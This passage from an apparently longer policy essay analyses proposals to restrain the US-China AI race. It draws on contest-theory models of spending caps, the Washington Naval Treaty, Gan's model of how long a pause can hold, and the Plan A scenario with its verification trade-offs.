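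Britain has the most ambitious current proposal. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a "Manchester Compact" that Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. Burnham wants four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should check their work, and the technology should benefit the public and be kept from bad actors. The UK's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The announcement mentions no penalty for a state that ignores them.

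As described, the compact can't change any state's odds, but it could if governments made the independent checks a condition for releasing a model or buying chips. Unlike the network of institutes, the G20 includes both the United States and China, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that Britain needs both on board.

*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has called Britain an "honest broker" on AI because of its expertise and its ties with Europe, the United States and China. Haig used the same phrase about his own role in the Falklands. By Kydd's reasoning, Britain's alliance with the United States should make it more persuasive in Washington than in Beijing. Even in Washington, Britain would have to persuade President Trump, who has dismissed warnings of existential danger from AI as a hoax.

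Britain also has no dedicated AI law to show other countries. The government wants international agreement before it legislates, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). And the AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

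### Scoring the body on the five conditions

| Condition | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Mostly met | The body gains nothing from either side's victory, though some of its funders do |
| Instrument | Not met | It controls no chips, and the contestants can veto UN sanctions against themselves |
| Information | Partly met | Inspectors can check what states declare, but states decide how much they see |
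| Commitment | Partly met | Its rules are hard to change, but governments decide whether to punish anyone |
| Coverage | Not met | A state can refuse to join, or leave |

An international body can commit to its rules better than Washington, which has reversed its own within months, because changing a treaty takes the consent of many governments. But a stable rule has little force if nobody punishes violations. As permanent members of the Security Council, the United States and China can each veto UN sanctions against themselves. Baruch wanted to remove the veto for this reason, but it is hard to imagine either country agreeing to that now.

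Countries can also stay out of an international body or leave it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Leaving an AI agency would be even easier for a country whose companies already lead in AI, since it would need no help from the agency.

The body could threaten a state's chip supply if the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines sold only to buyers the body had certified. In the running example, A would lose 19.4 in an open race from a supply cut that halved what its money buys. A gains 15.3 by breaking the cap of 5, so the threat would work if the body caught at least four violations in five. But the suppliers depend on the United States for their defence, and they would have to be as willing to cut off the United States as to cut off China.

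## Testing an agreement between the rivals themselves

Even if no outsider can punish both the United States and China, the two might agree to limit themselves. Contestants obey a contest designer because the designer can penalise them. Rivals who write their own rule have no such enforcer, so each keeps the rule only while it expects to gain more by complying than by cheating. The main penalty for cheating is that the other side stops complying too.

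That penalty matters only if there is something left to compete for. Suppose A and B in the running example compete repeatedly, each time for a new prize, and one act of cheating permanently ends their agreement. The last column shows how much each round must count, relative to the one before, for each contestant to keep to the agreement.

| Agreement | A's winnings | B's winnings | Least each round must count |
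|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 5.6 | |
| Cap of 5 on each | 45, or 60.3 by cheating once | 20, or 23.4 by cheating once | 96% for A, 19% for B |
| Cap of 10 on A and 6 on B | 52.5, or 57 by cheating once | 12.8, or 15.3 by cheating once | 36% for A, 26% for B |

The equal cap leaves A hardly better off than it would be racing, so A would lose little if the cap collapsed. The unequal cap cuts total effort from 33.3 to 16 and still lets A win 62.5 per cent of the time. A leader is much more likely to keep an agreement that preserves most of its lead.

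However, an AI race may have no next round. If the winner gains a decisive advantage, one successful act of cheating determines the outcome, and a side benefits from cheating under both caps. The agreement then works only if the other side can detect the cheating and respond before the race ends.

### How a cap can backfire

Such agreements usually set a cap, but a badly chosen one can increase the spending it is meant to reduce. Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, study two lobbyists in an all-pay auction, where the higher spender is certain to win.

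If the prize is worth 100 to A and 50 to B, A can always win by spending 50, because B would never spend more than that. B therefore spends nothing half the time, which lets A spend less. On average A spends 25 and B 12.5, a total of 37.5, and A wins three times in four.

A cap of 24 stops A from outspending B. Both spend 24, so the total rises to 48 and each wins half the time. Caps between 25 and 50 leave expected total spending unchanged, and only a cap below 18.75 lowers it. A's net winnings are 50 without a cap and 50 minus the cap when the cap is below 25, so no equal cap makes the leader better off. Che and Gale point out that a limit on research spending could likewise raise total spending and bring the innovation sooner.

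The raffle formula gives a different result. An equal cap of 15 makes B work slightly harder (12.4 instead of 11.1), but total effort still falls to 27.4, and any equal cap that binds lowers the total. The risk that a cap backfires therefore depends on how reliably a small lead brings victory, which nobody has measured for AI.

Later research suggests that tight caps are safer than loose ones. *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying* (Pastine and Pastine, 2006) allows for a politician who prefers one lobbyist's position, and finds that tightening a binding cap always reduces expected spending. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* (Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere, 2002) finds that a lower cap can raise spending in a particular contest but always lowers the total expected beforehand. This is somewhat reassuring for negotiators who don't know how badly each side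 wants to win.

A cap can also fail because contestants spend on something else. In a 2006 reply to critics, Che and Gale consider a stronger lobbyist who relies more on money and a weaker one who relies more on personal effort. A cap on money then hurts mainly the stronger one, which levels the contest and raises the two sides' total costs. The United States relies on its advantage in compute in the same way, so a limit on compute alone would favour China and push both countries towards better algorithms, which are harder to count.

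### The Washington Naval Treaty

The great naval powers tried an unequal cap in 1922. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington conference by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), some still under construction. The resulting treaty limited the capital ships of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. It also limited aircraft carriers and stopped most new battleship building for ten years.

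Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage and accepted 60. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands, which made it hard for either to fight near Japan. American codebreakers had also read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so Hughes knew that Japan would settle for 60.

The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not how many each navy could build, and the navies soon competed by building cruisers up to the 10,000-ton limit. This gap remained until 1930, when the London Naval Treaty capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the three largest navies.

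Many Japanese naval officers had always resented the ratio, and after the 1930 treaty they turned their anger on the civilian government that had signed it. An ultranationalist shot the prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, later that year. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, and its expansion in Asia made war with the United States more likely and an inferior fleet harder to accept. In 1934 Japan demanded equality, failed to get it and gave notice that it would leave. The limits ended in December 1936. Japan then built the battleship Yamato, with nearly twice the old maximum tonnage.

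The treaty restrained battleship building for about 14 years, though tight budgets helped, since voters in Britain and the United States wanted to spend less on their navies anyway. The treaty had no inspectors, and Japan understated the tonnage of some cruisers. But nobody could secretly build a fleet of battleships, and each ship took years to finish, so a navy that discovered a violation had time to respond.

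### How long a pause could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much time two AI powers would have. In the model, the follower starts six months behind. It advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's ideas, which closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. In the main example, absorbed ideas supply 81 per cent of its initial progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to absorb, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

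If both countries stop improving their models but keep building data centres, a secret programme would run faster the later it started. Compute doubles every six months in this scenario, and Gan assumes that this doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that broke the agreement in month 12 would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that broke it in month 24 would need only 5.7. The leader would have to discover the programme and restart its own before the follower caught up.

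Each government's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one breaks out of the pause undetected, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If the other discovers the breakout in time, it also returns to racing and both get 1. Cheating therefore no longer raises a government's expected payoff once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 per cent. That threshold is the 0.7 gained by cheating undetected, divided by the 2.2 difference between the payoffs from undetected and discovered cheating.

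Inspectors find violations at random, and the rate depends on how much the two governments spend on monitoring. With a 12-month window, one finding every 31 months is enough to deter cheating. Halving the window doubles the required rate. But neither government will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. At the assumed cost, that funds enough monitoring only while the window is at least 6.9 months, which is until month 18.9.

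| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes the leader a month | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause less dangerous, so both governments value the pause more. In the third case, the model stops applying at month 31.8, because the planned 36-month pause is then so close to its end that a cheating government could not catch up in time. Cooperation has not failed at that point. If monitoring costs double, the governments need a window of 13.8 months, but the pause begins with only 12.

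These dates follow from assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan chose the values that produce the payoffs, including the worth of survival and control, and says no evidence guides them. The cost of monitoring, the growth of compute and a fixed 12-month window for catching a cheating leader are also assumptions. The follower's lag and catch-up time come from the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. If the window for catching the leader shrinks as compute grows, cooperation may last only until month 12.4.

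The model also shows only when cheating stops being attractive. At the lowest rate of monitoring that deters cheating, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 25 per cent would take more than twice the monitoring that either side is willing to pay for.

A follower also has to gain something by cheating. In the main example, a follower that breaks out on the first day and draws no response overtakes the paused leader. But the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI better than the top human experts. The breakout therefore helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for an attack.

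Finally, the payoffs assume less danger than the scenario Gan borrows, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. At that level of risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than rejoin the race, so its threat to rejoin isn't credible. Safety research during the pause slowly makes racing less dangerous, and the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

### Rivals close to parity

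Gan finds that an equal is a harder partner for the leader than a weaker rival, even though neither side would have to accept an inferior position. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind relies entirely on its own research and catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, more than either side would accept. If the two are also equal in capability, a secret programme immediately puts the cheat ahead. An agreement can then work only if a small lead is useless. Cooperation never starts if a six-month lead is decisive, and it lasts until month 12.4 if a lead must reach 12 months to be decisive.

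Gan's formula for a follower that copies nothing gives a rough estimate for the present case. With Dan Wang's estimate of a sevenfold American advantage in compute, a pause would hold for about eight months if the lead is six months, and for nearly fourteen if it is nine. Copying would shorten both periods, and both depend on Gan's assumed values.

This seems to favour handicapping China first and negotiating later. In the model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's ideas lengthens it to 14.9 months, so better security at American laboratories might delay China longer than tighter chip controls would.

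But a handicap also changes what the follower gains from a deal. Gan's main example gives each side half of the control over the future if they race. If the leader would get 55 per cent, the follower has less to lose by racing, so deterring it takes more monitoring, and the agreement ends at month 10.8 instead of 18.9. At 60 per cent it ends at month 2.9. Gan does not combine the longer catch-up time with the changed odds, so the net effect is uncertain. In the running example, halving the weight on B's effort moves the odds by 13 points, more than either shift in Gan's example. It also reduces what the two sides would save by agreeing to halve their efforts, from 11.1 to 8 for A and from 5.6 to 4 for B.

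Chip controls could also make the follower more independent. If China replaces what it used to buy or copy with its own chips and research, it becomes the kind of rival that leaves the least time to respond. A leader that wants an agreement should therefore negotiate while the controls still work, rather than wait for a lead so wide that the follower has little reason to sign.

### When stopping is in a state's own interest

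Monitoring is necessary in Gan's game because each country always gains by cheating on a partner that doesn't notice. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, dispute this for superintelligence. They argue that if it is powerful enough to defeat a nuclear-armed state, losing control of it would also threaten the state that builds it. States would then prefer mutual restraint to any race and would race only if they expected others to.

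Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a loss of control must be for rival states to prefer pausing. Two states each choose to race, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the racer wins, or to pause, which the paper treats as perfectly safe. By their formulas, when the states are evenly matched, well informed and see losing as a total loss, each prefers to pause if the other does once it thinks a catastrophe would be about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. Each would pause even while its rival raced only if it thought a catastrophe would be about 8.9 times as bad. Between the two figures, a moratorium depends on each state trusting the other to pause.

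Here a wide gap makes agreement harder, unlike in Gan's model. A leader that would win 73 per cent of the time joins a mutual pause when the cost is only 0.4, but the laggard holds out until the cost reaches 2.8, because cutting corners is its best chance of winning. The two results are compatible, because a distant laggard has more reason to cheat but its rival has more time to respond. That fits the earlier model of sharing technology, in which a deal worked only when the gap was moderate.

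The thresholds are low for anyone who thinks uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everybody, but the model makes pausing unusually attractive because a state that pauses can still win later and runs no risk when it does. Pausing in the model is therefore more like slow, careful development than a ban. Leaders' beliefs also matter. Roussel and colleagues cite polls, open letters and new safety institutes as signs that governments are becoming more worried. Most of this evidence is American or British, and President Trump revoked one item, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, in January 2025.

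### Inspections that endanger the inspected

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why rivals often fail to sign agreements that would benefit both. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but the same information can help an enemy plan an attack, and sometimes no level of openness is both sufficient and safe. They trace this problem through Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers' arming between the world wars, and the Cold War.

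An inspector who checks a training run may learn how to copy it, and one who counts chips learns which buildings to bomb. Gan leaves this danger out and counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes. The danger could decide the outcome, since in Gan's main example no agreement can start once the cost of monitoring rises by about three quarters. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the civilian economy, and that kind of separation has made verification easier in the past. But today's frontier models are commercial products, and companies train them and serve customers on the same kinds of chips.

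*Verification for International AI Governance* examines this trade-off and still concludes that verification may be workable. Inspectors would have to check that declared data centres are doing what their owners report, and that there are no hidden ones. The second check is harder, as it is with nuclear material, because a state can't easily prove that it has no hidden sites.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for such an agreement is Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and allow superintelligence only in 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the aim is to spread the change over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

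Under Plan A, each government would control its own companies, with no global regulator, and everyone would publish their research methods so that each side could see what the other allowed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that about 99 per cent of the compute that matters sits in data centres large enough to declare, and that monitoring equipment would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new one (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

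*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of Plan A's authors, estimates both sides of the trade-off that worries Coe and Vaynman. Publishing all research would give outsiders about 90 per cent of the information that matters for safety, but would also let secret projects use 38 per cent of the progress in capabilities. Keeping auditors isolated would cut that 38 per cent to 7 per cent, but would tell outsiders almost nothing. These are one author's estimates. Plan A favours openness partly on the expectation that a secret Chinese project would have only about 0.5 per cent of the world's compute. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, such a project would move at about 7 per cent of the speed of one that used all the world's compute.

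The plan's pause lasts five years, much longer than cooperation lasts in Gan's main example, and the world would keep adding compute throughout. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal collapsed, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had signed. That added danger is small for someone who already expects disaster, but large for someone who puts the risk of disaster at 10 per cent.

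Plan A would make the new compute easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could defend them there, so each would destroy its own before the other could seize them, and both would return to agreed smaller stocks. The agreement would then depend on the vulnerability of these data centres instead of the designer's authority, and it would weaken the main factor shortening Gan's response window.

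*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before one side destroys the other's data centres. When a Chinese company makes a worrying discovery in the scenario, the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree. There is no sign that AI is about to escape control as clear as a missile launch on radar, and a country whose economy depended less on AI might start destroying data centres to gain an advantage. One of the plan's authors replied that openness with improvised bargaining would still be better than the present situation. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why either government would put so much of its economy within its rival's reach.

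Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent. It gives a deal about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or badly degrading in its first ten years, and a secret project about a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the deal. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, since slower American progress would also slow Chinese imitators. In Gan's model, a leader can stop alone for up to 12 months before the follower catches up, which leaves some room for this approach, but less with each month that China doesn't respond.

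### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were necessary but gave no details, while China spoke of keeping AI always under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included that promise.

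None of this limits how much either country may spend, build or train. The military promise resembles one that President Biden and Xi made in November 2024, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither promise came with a way to check compliance. The incident channel may be more useful, because governments that can ask each other about a suspicious event should lose less time and make fewer mistakes. In Gan's example, a one-month delay in responding to a violation ends cooperation four months sooner.

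Their trade truce is a better guide to what the two can sustain. Each can read the other's regulations on the day they appear and restore its own suspended restrictions within days, so cheating is easy to see and quick to punish. Even so, Washington introduced its remote-access rule during the truce, much as navies in the 1920s turned to cruisers after a treaty limited their battleships. Training runs inside a guarded data centre are neither easy to see nor quick to punish.

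### Scoring the agreement on the five conditions

The scores are for a verified agreement to cap or pause frontier development, which does not yet exist.

| Condition | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Partly met | Both sides gain from a calmer race, but each still wants to win it |
| Instrument | Mostly met | Each government can restrain its own companies, though effort can move to whatever the rule leaves out |
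| Information | Partly met | Inspectors could count declared chips, but neither government has agreed to let them in |
| Commitment | Not met | Each side can leave when cheating pays, and the time to respond shrinks as compute grows |
| Coverage | Mostly met | Both main contestants are inside the agreement, though a third state could catch up |

An agreement between the rivals does best on coverage, where the other candidates fail, because the two states that would have to obey the rule wrote it themselves. A long pause would give other countries time to catch up, so the two states would eventually need the chip suppliers' help to keep a third competitor out.

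Commitment is the main weakness, and short renewable pauses could ease it. In Gan's main example, an 11-month pause ends before a cheating follower can catch up, so the leader keeps its lead even if inspectors miss the cheating. A renewal would have to be shorter, because by month 12 the catch-up time has fallen to 8.6 months. A 12-month mutual pause still cuts the chance of catastrophe in the borrowed scenario from 80 per cent to 27 per cent, if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If it can't, even a 24-month pause leaves the chance at 79 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for a race. Short pauses don't protect the follower from a leader that cheats, so China would have more reason than the United States to insist on inspectors.
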